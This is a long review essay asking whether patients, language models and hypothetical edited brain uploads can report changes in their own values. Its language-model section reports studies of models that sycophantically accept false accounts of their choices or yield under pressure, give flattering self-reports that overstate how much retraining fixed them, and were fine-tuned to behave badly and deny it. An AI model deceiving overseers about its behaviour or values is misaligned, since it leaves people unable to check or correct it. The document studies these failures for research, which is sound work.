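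Reassuring averages and alarming individual cases can both be accurate. About one in ten patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus develop changes in mood or behaviour that disrupt their lives. If one patient in ten became more impulsive by two standard deviations, a dramatic change, and the other nine stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.2 standard deviations. A study of 20 or 30 people would probably not detect that rise, although the families of the two or three affected patients would have noticed the change in them.

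There is much less evidence about values. Wilt and colleagues group values with goals and social attitudes, in a layer of personality between broad traits and the story a person tells about their life. They found little research on that layer, and most of it was about progress towards goals such as getting back to work or seeing friends. It is therefore largely an assumption that patients' values stay the same after deep brain stimulation (DBS).

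### How reliable are caregivers?

Caregivers see the patient every day, and informants often know things that people leave out of their own accounts, as Oltmanns and colleagues found with healthy people. But informant reports can also be wrong, so a patient whose account differs from the caregiver's is not necessarily mistaken.

Caregivers live with the changes they describe, which may affect how they see them. Those in Melbourne whose partners were declining mentally were under the most strain, and some were seriously ill themselves. An exhausted wife may see selfishness where a visitor would see fatigue. Many caregivers also know which changes to fear. One had read before the operation that DBS could make compulsive behaviour worse. But caregivers don't always see what they expect. In one case, the patient's compulsions had already harmed the relationship, and the caregiver worried that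 DBS would make them worse but afterwards reported no change.

A relationship changes when someone who has needed help for years no longer needs it. One of the Brisbane patients told his wife that she was controlling him. She thought she was helping him, as she always had, and felt that the treatment had brought out a dark side in him. He was unwell at the time and she may have been right, but his complaint would also make sense coming from a man who could suddenly look after himself.

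Families can miss slow changes. *Behind closed doors*, a case study of a family whose father had dementia, reports that they dated his first symptoms to about eight years before the diagnosis, but only in retrospect. They had lived with his apathy and hoarding for years as both gradually got worse.

Caregivers must also remember what the patient used to be like, and their memories are no more reliable than anyone else's. If a wife expects the disease to have changed her husband, she may remember him as more patient than he was, just as the students on the study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they were. Only a description written before the change avoids this problem, and few families write one.

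### A self-portrait that is out of date

Some brain conditions reduce people's awareness of their own deficits or changes. Doctors call this anosognosia, and first used the word for stroke patients who did not realise that one side of their body was paralysed. In frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain, personality often changes before memory does. Patients can become cold, withdrawn or tactless, and typically do not notice the change.

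Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, measured awareness of personality change in 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy people of similar age. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their own personality. A close relative filled it in twice, describing the person now and before the illness. The scores cover eight traits, and ten points is about one standard deviation in the general population.

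The table shows the average results for the patients with frontotemporal dementia, for the six traits that changed most.

| Trait | Change reported by relatives | Self-rating minus relatives' rating of the past | Self-rating minus relatives' rating of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof | +21.9 | +1.3 | −20.7 |
| Outgoing | −21.4 | −2.6 | +18.8 |
| Submissive | +16.6 | +1.2 | −15.4 |
| Dominant | −16.0 | −7.1 | +8.9 |
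| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −4.8 | −15.5 |
| Warm | −7.4 | +4.9 | +12.3 |

On all six traits, the patients' descriptions of themselves were closer to their earlier personality than to their present one. In the first three rows, these descriptions had hardly changed. They reflected between 6 and 12 percent of the change in personality (the second column divided by the first). Rankin and colleagues conclude that these patients had stopped updating their self-image when they fell ill.

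Self-flattery could produce some of the same pattern. The patients had become less likeable, so if they rated themselves too kindly, their ratings would be close to their old personalities. The last two rows suggest that they did, because they rated themselves as warmer and less cold-hearted than their relatives said they had ever been. Flattery less obviously explains why their ratings for aloofness and submissiveness were so close to the old ones. The old ratings also came from the relatives' memories, and if the relatives had idealised the past, the patients' self-ratings would be a less accurate description of their former personalities. There were 12 patients and their scores varied widely, so the average could match the past better than most of the individual ratings do.

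The patients with Alzheimer's disease knew themselves better, even though memory usually fails first in that disease, so poor memory doesn't explain the results. Their relatives described them as much less dominant than before, a drop of 16.9 points, and the patients' own descriptions showed nearly two thirds of that drop. But they too described themselves as being as outgoing and as submissive as they used to be. So a patient can notice one personality change and miss another that is happening at the same time.

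One woman with Alzheimer's disease had a much more outdated view of her own personality. Klein and colleagues studied her under the initials KR, and *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* summarises the case. Her description of herself matched how her daughter and son-in-law said she used to behave, but not how her daughter and professional caregiver said she behaved at the time of the study. She could describe her daughter's character but not that of the caregiver, whom she had met more recently. This suggests that she was no longer learning what people were like, including herself. If so, her self-description was outdated because she had never learned that her personality had changed, and she had no need to protect herself from that knowledge.

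These patients make the opposite mistake to most of the healthy people in earlier sections. The students who read about spanking seem to have known roughly what they now believed, and moved their memory of their past views towards it. The patients with frontotemporal dementia described their past personality fairly accurately, but as if it were their current one. Both groups would say that they hadn't changed. We can detect a student's error by comparing what she remembers with her old answers, but a dementia patient's old and new questionnaires would match, making it look as if nothing had changed.

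Some patients who seem unaware of a change may not mind it. *Loss of Insight and Functional Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia* argues that the problem is often a lack of concern, known as anosodiaphoria. Such a patient will say no if a doctor asks whether anything is wrong, but if she asks whether he now walks out in the middle of conversations, he may say yes and see no reason why anyone should be upset.

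### Gambling, shopping and sex

Dopamine agonists, Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine, make some patients gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, cite a large study in which 17 percent of patients on these drugs had such problems, and another in which more than half had them at some point within five years. Few patients mention these problems unless asked.

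Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, warned doctors against relying on what patients say about themselves. According to Staubo and colleagues, the study compared patients' and caregivers' answers to the same questionnaire in a sample of 64. Caregivers reported more hypersexuality, pointless repetitive activity and compulsive overuse of Parkinson's drugs than the patients did.

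When Staubo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 42 pairs in Norway and Sweden, they did not get the same result. On the main questionnaire, patients scored an average of 8.7 and caregivers 8.4. Twenty patients reported more problems than their caregiver did, 17 reported fewer, and five pairs gave the same total. On the questionnaire that Baumann-Vogel and colleagues had used, patients reported significantly more problems than caregivers.

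Patients and caregivers often disagreed considerably, even though their average scores were similar. The two scores for a patient could typically differ by up to about 19 points in either direction, more than twice the average score. Five patients (12 percent) scored above the threshold for a disorder, three for hypersexuality, one for shopping and one for binge eating. Three caregivers (7 percent) put the patient above a threshold, but only two of them agreed with the patient, one about shopping and the other about binge eating. The third reported both compulsive shopping and binge eating in a patient who had reported neither at that level. No caregiver of the three patients with hypersexuality put them above the threshold.

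Staubo and colleagues suggest that patients with the most severe problems may hide them from caregivers, out of shame or because they don't want to give up the drug. The three patients evidently knew about their problems, since they had told the researchers. Their caregivers may not have known, or may have preferred not to write the problems down. Anyone who assumed the caregivers' reports were correct would have concluded that these patients were exaggerating.

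The two studies may disagree because their patients differed. Baumann-Vogel and colleagues' patients had been ill for longer (11.8 years on average, against 7.6) and reported more problems with impulse control (an average of 8.6 on the questionnaire both studies used, against 6.5). Staubo and colleagues excluded anyone with signs of cognitive impairment, and fewer than half of the 100 patients in the wider project had complete answers from a caregiver. Patients and doctors have also become more aware of these side effects since the earlier study, which may make the effects easier to recognise and admit.

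A compulsion does not seem to require a general loss of self-awareness. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* compared 17 patients with an active impulse-control disorder to 17 without one, and found that those with the disorder were at least as self-aware. But part of the test measured how well patients and caregivers agreed about everyday lapses of memory and planning, and a patient can recognize those lapses without recognizing that he has a gambling problem.

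### Why might a patient deny having changed?

Suppose a man has had deep brain stimulation (DBS) for a year. His wife says he has become reckless with money, but he says he hasn't changed. There are at least five possible explanations, and they require different evidence.

He may be right. Perhaps he always spent freely and his wife has started to worry because he has retired. Bank statements from before and after the operation would help settle this, as would friends' descriptions of him from before it. The doctors could also lower the current and see whether the spending stopped. Doctors in Brisbane treated a prompt response to such adjustments as their main evidence that stimulation was to blame. This evidence would be stronger if the patient, his family and the person judging his behaviour were all unaware of when the current had changed.

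He may agree that he spends more but regard it as his true self coming back. He may be comparing himself with how he was at 40, while his wife may be comparing him with the cautious invalid of the last ten years. Asking "compared with when?" could resolve the disagreement, and someone who knew him at 40 could check his answer. One Brisbane wife partly accepted this kind of explanation. She thought her husband was like an exaggerated version of his younger self. People also tend to call a change a recovery when they like it. The Brisbane families often blamed the device for irritability and lost inhibitions, but attributed new energy and generosity to the real person.

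The patient's memory may have adjusted, so that he thinks he was always a big spender. He would then describe his present habits correctly but his past ones wrongly. To test this, researchers could ask patients to rate themselves before surgery and to recall those ratings a year later, as Wolfe and Williams did with beliefs about spanking. The questions would need to be about specific behavior, such as how often patients bought something without telling their spouse. Patients who rated only how "careful with money" they were might mean something different by the phrase the second time, a problem called response shift.

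The patient's ability to monitor himself may be impaired. If so, his description of himself now would be wrong, and would probably resemble how he or people who knew him had described him before the operation. He might remember each purchase and still not see that together they were out of character. Showing him his old answers would not help, because he would agree with them. A video of his behaviour or a list of what he had spent that month would be a better test, though a patient who doesn't care would not react to the list.

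Alternatively, a patient may know that he has changed but not want to say so. If he enjoys how he feels, he has a motive to hide the change from a doctor who might turn the current down. In Melbourne, one caregiver went to appointments because the patient would otherwise have told the neurologist that he was fine. Concealment should depend on who is asking and what they might do about it. If a patient admits the spending on a confidential questionnaire but not to the doctor who controls the device, he isn't blind to it. If he denies it to everyone, he may still be hiding it.

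More than one of these can be true of the same man, and which matters most may change during treatment. He might not notice the change while the current is high, then recognise it once the current is lower but be too ashamed to mention it.

Doctors can usually reverse the effects of DBS, so they can ask a patient about an episode during it and again afterwards. If he sees nothing wrong at the time but is appalled later, the stimulation probably impaired his judgement of himself. One of the Melbourne patients came close to this. After talking with a caregiver, the patient laughed at some of the ideas from that time, such as buying unneeded heaters. A retired teacher in Brisbane, however, had angry outbursts that stopped only after surgeons moved one of her electrodes. Her husband said afterwards that she still believed she had been fine, and that a video of herself would have surprised her.

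## Can language models tell that their own behaviour has been changed?

Researchers can edit a language model and then question it, much as they might with an upload if one existed. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the network predicts the next word of a text. Researchers can alter the weights or the signals passing through the network as it works. They can also run the unaltered model beside the altered one, which no neurologist can do with a patient.

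Language models differ from brains, however, and usually have no memory of having been different. A model's weights hold what it has learned, but no record of what the weights were before. For most models, the closest thing to a memory of recent events is the text of the current conversation. So when a model says its values haven't changed, it isn't remembering the old ones. At best, it is accurately describing its current values, and someone else has to compare that description with an earlier one.

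### Reading back the transcript

Wu, whose human annotators mostly missed switched answers, gave a similar task to 15 language models. Each model read two answers to a question, picked the better one and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. In a pilot, one model rejected an answer as "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised it as clear and relevant after being told that it had preferred that answer.

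The nine best models seem to do far better than people, but their choices and reasons were still in the conversation. The shoppers at the jam stall would also have done better if they'd had a note they had written saying which jam they preferred and why. Anyone reading the transcript could also have caught the mistake, so catching it does not require self-knowledge.

Wu then repeated the test with each model's first reply cut down to a bare label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false choice rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent of cases. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six still caught nearly every switch. Wu concludes that some models had only been matching the claim against the wording of their earlier explanation, while others looked at the two answers again. But the label was still a correct record of DeepSeek-R1's choice, and the model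 overlooked or overrode it about half the time.

A model could plausibly accept a false account of its choice even when it has noticed the error, because language models tend to agree with users. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, and the median model gave way in 91.4 percent of cases. A model that hides the error in this way would be like a participant who notices the switch but says nothing out of politeness.

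Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to pick the correct latitude for a city from two options, then asked again, sometimes adding advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible, and 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Much of its apparent tendency to stick with its first answer came from having that answer in view.

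If a model hasn't written down a choice, it may have no earlier choice to report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines asking a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Two runs of the same model with the same text so far are in the same state, but when later asked for the number, one may answer 7 and the other 3, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In that case, neither run had settled on a number before the question. A model may likewise produce reasons for its behaviour only when someone asks for them.

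### Words the model did not write

If models rely on their transcripts, a false transcript should mislead them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They collected questions, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games, that the model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they added text to the model's side of the conversation that argued for the option it normally rejected, and asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its words.

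Claude Opus 4.5 identified inserted text in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. The rates were low partly because the question required an immediate answer without reasoning. With the most effective questioning, the model identified 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning.

Identifying an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers made up an entire earlier answer, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 28 percent of cases. When they wrote only the start of its answer, in 28 percent of cases it identified the text as foreign but still argued for the position it expressed. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to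 its usual one. A careful reader who knew the model's habits could use the same clues to spot an insertion.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 smaller, openly available models. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model continued from there. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 percent. They attributed the word to a typo, a joke of their own or the user's question. One model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained that it had meant to say "That's all!"

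All 19 models became less certain of the next few words after a swap, which Cetoli takes as a sign that they registered it internally. But an out-of-place word like "rowboat" makes the next words harder to predict, even for a reader who doesn't know where it came from. Nobody had told the models that tampering was possible, and a misplaced word is usually best explained as a typo. People in the Swedish park similarly assumed they had misread the question when they saw their reversed survey answers.

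### Concepts placed in the network

A transcript can't reveal a change that leaves no trace in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made such changes by altering a model's activations, the signals that pass through the network as it processes text. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation, a method called concept injection.

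Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, it noticed the injection and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered no.

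It failed in most trials. In one, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did much worse when Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only two of 50 replies then suggested that it had detected the concept.

Lindsey also tested whether a model could recognise its own intentions. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting the concept of bread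 after the forced reply.

This suggests that the model's check used an internal trace of what it had been about to say, which is closer to self-knowledge than rereading a transcript. But the check failed when Lindsey altered the trace as well as the word. The model was then in a worse position than the man who praised the earrings, because he might still have remembered the face he had actually chosen.

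Later studies disagree about how common this ability is and what it consists of. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied an earlier injection, though its activations contained signs that it had detected the injection. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document made the model's reports more accurate, whereas expecting a change distorted people's memories on the study-skills course.

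Some researchers think that models may detect only that something is abnormal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that this still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't simply that change turned into words. It traced the reports to a small set of components found in three model families. Either way, noticing a disturbance is less useful than knowing what it was. When Lindsey injected strong random patterns into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible pattern and were probably made up.

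### Made harmful, then asked

An injection lasts for one conversation, but fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, alters the weights and so affects every later conversation. It can also have unintended effects. For example, models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions may start giving cruel or dangerous advice on other subjects.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure computer code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves. In one indirect rating method, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and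 the other for "harmful".

The models rated themselves as more harmful after the harmful training and less harmful after the retraining. Across 15 versions, the correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Each model only described itself as it was, and the researchers made the comparison, so none of the models had to notice a change.

After retraining, however, the trivia models' self-ratings overstated how much they had improved. Their average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. But the scores had been close before, and someone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had worked much better than it did. The problem was mainly in the two smaller models,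 since the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18.

The models may also have rated themselves correctly without examining anything, because training that makes a model write like a villain could also make it describe itself as one. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) showed that the first effect can occur without the second. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material, then asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. After training on risky financial, medical or sporting advice, the model chose the harmful description in at least 96 percent of runs. After training on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, it chose the well-behaved description every time.

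Yet the versions trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful of the six. On a rating scale, the three that called themselves well behaved rated themselves somewhat more harmful than the original model had rated itself (0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04). Their self-descriptions had therefore changed a little, but not enough to affect a choice between two options. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more typical only 14 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for its harmless answers.

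### Training a model to report

Researchers have also trained models to describe what fine-tuning did to them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a model different habits, then trained one add-on module that makes any copy state its habit when asked. They tested the module on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly and deny it. With the module attached, 50 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The module worked less well on two habits that the original model already had when the module's training began. Models reported these in 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when they acquired the same habits later.

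These researchers had planted the habits, so they knew what to look for. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied unplanned changes. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and compared each with its original version on 1,523 safety questions in 13 categories. Then they asked some of the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

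The table shows the percentage of correct answers on models or categories left out of the module's training. "Commonest answer" means always giving the most frequent answer in the training data. "Outside classifier" is a separate program that reads the model's activations.

| Test and original model | Asked directly | With module | Commonest answer | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, Qwen | 12.9 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
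| New models, Gemma | 29.4 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| New categories, Qwen | 26.7 | 66.9 | 43.7 | 64.8 |
| New categories, Gemma | 23.2 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| Both new, Qwen | 22.3 | 56.3 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Both new, Gemma | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 47.1 |

Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33 percent of the time. Without the module, the models did worse than that, perhaps because they tended to give the same answer whatever had happened to them. The module raised accuracy to between 52 and 73 percent, which is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the hardest test, where both the models and the categories were new, the module beat that baseline by about eight percentage points for Qwen and one for Gemma.

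The outside classifier did nearly as well as the module in some tests and better in one, so it is doubtful that the module gives the model any special access to itself. It may work more like a measuring instrument whose readings are worded in the first person. The module also has information that people usually lack about themselves, because it receives the original network's signals and the changes made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. When Yoshida and colleagues supplied only one of these inputs in the hardest Qwen test, accuracy fell from 32.5 to about 18 on a stricter score that also counted the size of the change.

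### Descriptions of AI in general

Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people explain their own behaviour any better than outsiders would. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, for behaviours such as lying under pressure or dropping a correct answer when a user objects. Then they asked each model how often it would behave in these ways in various situations.

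The average correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour was 0.04, which makes the predictions almost useless. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better still, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by up to 15 percentage points. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not significantly better at describing themselves than the smaller models, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

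*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a similar result from a questionnaire about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests. The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. The highest, for wordiness, was 0.40.

These results are compatible with the 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues found. Their versions of GPT-4.1 ranged from almost harmless to very harmful, so even rough self-descriptions could rank them almost correctly. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model a much more specific question: which situations would bring out its faults. A model's self-description might reflect a large change in its general character even if the model can't say in which situations that change would appear.

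### Which reports follow the change?

A network can contain information about a change that the model does not report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a simple classifier could tell from two models' activations whether researchers had interfered with them, with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found an even wider gap between the information in the network and the model's reports. Researchers injected a pain-like state that changed a model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name that state without error. Without that training, almost none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did.

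A model's account of its own behaviour will reflect a change only if something connects the change to the model's answer. In Wu's experiment, the transcript provided that connection. In the models that called themselves harmful, the training had probably altered the self-description along with the behaviour. The add-on modules learned the connection from hundreds of examples for which the researchers already knew the answer. Without such a connection, a model answers from what it has learned about AI systems in general, and it can sound just as confident.

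Researchers can test for the connection by altering some copies of a model, leaving others alone, and asking all of them the same question. If the altered copies answer no differently from the rest, their reassurances are no evidence about that kind of change. Even if the answers differ, researchers need to check that the altered copies' answers match their behaviour, as the half-reformed trivia models show.

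Training a model on records of its own behaviour is not a fully reliable remedy. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on measurements of each model's past behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to behave, like the dementia patients with an outdated picture of themselves.

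## Could an edited upload be believed when it says its values are unchanged?

An upload, as a working copy of a person's brain, would have that person's memories, whereas a language model usually has no memory of what it was like before its last round of training. Asked whether its values had changed, an upload could do what people do and compare what it remembers valuing with what it values now. People often get this comparison wrong, and an upload might get it wrong for the same reasons, or because of an edit (a deliberate alteration of its simulated brain).

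Nobody has uploaded a person, so any claim about edited uploads is a prediction from other evidence. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They call this an emulation, to distinguish it from a simulation, which produces similar behaviour without reproducing the brain's internal processes.

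The difference matters when someone asks the software about itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. This overstates how reliable an emulation's memory would be. A faithful copy of a human brain would also misremember whatever the human misremembered, so an upload of the Harvard churchgoer would probably also have told Vaillant that he had the wrong person.

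### How far brain emulation has come

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The field also has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful.

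In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported 91 percent accuracy in the fly's behaviour, but acknowledged that its simulated neurons could not change their connections, so it could not form long-term memories. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the simulated body came with its own routines for walking and grooming. The brain model only had to switch them on, and even a random signal could have produced convincing behaviour.

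That September, after the release of a wiring diagram of a male fly's whole central nervous system, people made virtual flies play video games. Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these were not uploads either. A wiring diagram counts the connections between neurons but omits, among other things, how strong each connection is and how long a signal takes to cross it. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

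### Why anyone would edit an upload

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually, and that one way would be to scan their brains into a computer and enhance the result. Andregg promises future human uploads that are "editable" and "aligned, with your values", but the announcement doesn't explain how anyone would find out whether an edit had changed those values.

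Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, focused more on economic incentives. An employer could run thousands of copies of one worker, alter their software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, keep the versions that performed best and delete the rest. Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the worker impaired or mentally ill. He also worried that if an alteration raised productivity, competition could force everyone to adopt it even if it risked changing the worker's values.

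Shulman thought employers could get a clear picture of copies' loyalties through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software. But psychological tests usually rely heavily on what people say about themselves, and Shulman does not discuss how well they would work on someone whose self-knowledge had also been altered.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about making an accurate copy, and their chapter on validation deals with errors in the model. They come closest to a test of character with a "personalized Turing test", in which others who know the person try to tell whether answers come from the person or the emulation. They mention this test under a goal that they call poorly understood and set aside. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that developers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, but left open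 whether they could do it precisely enough to be safe.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects only "a limited set of tweaks" to emulated minds ("ems") to be possible, because brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them. Hanson's ems agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time. Courts use archived copies to help establish what an em knew and intended, and ems can read the surface of one another's minds by putting corresponding brain areas into the same state. Any of these practices might help to check an edited mind, but Hanson describes them as part of ems' everyday lives.

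### The argument for distrust

The case against taking an edited upload's word can be set out in four steps.

1. An upload would have human memory and human introspection.
2. Human memory and introspection often miss changes in a person's own attitudes.
3. An edit may also alter whatever would have noticed it.
4. So when an edited upload sincerely says that its values are unchanged, its statement is weak evidence that they are.

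The argument implies that when the upload says its values haven't changed, this should not move anyone's opinion very far, though the upload may be right.

The first step is true of a good emulation almost by definition, but early emulations might remember less well than people do. An upload that, like Eon's fly, could not form long-term memories would resemble KR, the woman with Alzheimer's disease whose picture of herself had stopped updating. It might describe its old personality accurately and never learn that it had a new one.

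Uploads could also have better records than people do. Hanson expects them to save audio-visual recordings of their lives and to be able to afford an archive copy every five minutes of experienced time. A recording would show an upload what it used to do and say, but would be less useful for showing how much it had cared. An owner who can edit the upload can probably edit the recordings too.

### Would it help to know about the edit?

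The best objection to applying the human results to uploads is that an edited upload would normally know somebody had altered it, and the people questioning it would be asking about exactly that. The students who wrote essays against student control had no reason to suspect that an hour's writing would change their minds. The woman who set off on foot to reach her husband, however, knew she wasn't herself because she knew the clinic had turned up the current that day.

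However, knowing about a possible change has not always helped people. Most of the voters who read about biased memory decided it didn't apply to them, and the students on the study-skills course remembered an improvement that had not happened.

Ross's account of memory suggests how an edited upload could misreport its own changes. Suppose the engineers tell a man's upload that an edit will make him more patient, by about two points out of ten. It does, but it also unintentionally lowers his concern for fairness by four points. If he has no clear memory of how he felt before, he will estimate his old attitudes by starting from his present ones and adjusting for the changes he expects, which are two more points of patience and no change in fairness. He will report exactly those changes, and the engineers will take this as confirmation, although he has only repeated their forecast.

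They would learn more by telling him only that something may have changed. They could also tell some unedited uploads the same thing. If those uploads reported as many changes as the edited ones did, the warning would be causing the reports.

### Are values easier to keep track of?

People are sometimes good at noticing that they have changed. The students in Robins's study judged changes in their own personality with moderate accuracy, most voters remembered which candidate they had supported, and people in the park were better at catching reversals of their extreme answers. Strong values might be even easier to remember, because people act on them. A woman who has been a vegetarian for 20 years and wakes up wanting lamb will notice the change by the time she chooses what to eat.

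On the other hand, the Harvard man who had demonstrated against joining one war had forgotten it by the time he was supporting another, and the churchgoer had forgotten years of going to Mass. But these are two cases from a large study, and both men had decades to forget, so they don't show that people often forget what their deepest values used to be, which researchers have hardly tested. The human evidence therefore gives the most reason to distrust reports about mild opinions, and an upload may deserve more trust when it says that it still loves its children than when it says that its view of inheritance tax hasn't changed.

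An edit might also be easier to notice than an ordinary change of heart. People who lose their faith can usually point to an argument, a death or a slow drift away from church. An edited upload would have no such memory and might find that strange, or it might make up a reason, as the stocking shoppers did.

### Can an edit disable the alarm?

People with frontotemporal dementia can lose a trait and the ability to notice the loss at the same time. Lindsey could mislead a language model about its own intentions by altering the internal trace it used to check them.

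Engineers could do this to an upload without intending to. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that building an emulation requires little understanding of how the whole brain works, since a program that copies the parts correctly should reproduce the behavior of the whole. If they are right, people will be able to run and alter an upload before they know which parts of it do the self-monitoring. An edit meant to change one thing could easily affect another, as the current used to treat a patient's tremor sometimes reaches circuits for emotion.

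Many edits would not do this, though. Even with electrodes in their brains, most of the Melbourne patients described much the same changes as their caregivers did. How much to trust an edited upload depends on what the edit changed.

### Four edits to the same person

Imagine that engineers are editing an upload of a retired teacher who gave a tenth of her income to famine relief for 30 years. After each edit, they ask her whether her values have changed.

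| What the edit alters | Her values | Her probable answer | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation only | Changed | "Yes" if something makes her compare, otherwise "no" | Sometimes |
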